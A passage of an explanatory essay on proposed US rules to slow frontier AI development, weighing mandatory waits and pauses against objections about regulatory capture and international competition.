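The rule would also need to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by introducing several small improvements. Ord's alternatives include a limit on how much AI may improve each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability, and bans on particular forms of self-improvement. A monthly limit would cover small improvements too, but it requires a precise measure of ability, and existing estimates of Anthropic's speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9. Pauses at particular levels need less precision, since a regulator would only have to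 decide whether a model can do a specified job.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some force against compulsory assessments. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a challenger with $100 million would spend a fifth. Officials who depended on the leading companies for technical advice might also use their power to block training mainly against newcomers.

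The objection is weaker against the wait, which is hardest on whoever has the strongest model. Whether the law would protect the leaders depends on details that Congress could settle, such as how large a company must be before it has to comply, who pays for the tests, and whether the testers are independent of the companies that proposed them.

Competition between countries is a harder problem. Suppose a company has a three-month lead over a foreign rival and loses 25 days to the wait three times a year. That is 75 days a year, so its lead disappears after about 15 months if the rival doesn't wait. A company acting alone would face the same loss against domestic competitors, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept evaluators but will not slow down by itself. The loss would be much smaller if the rival's government imposed the same wait and each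 side could verify the other's compliance, which is why the employees asked in their letter for an international effort and for the tools to come first.
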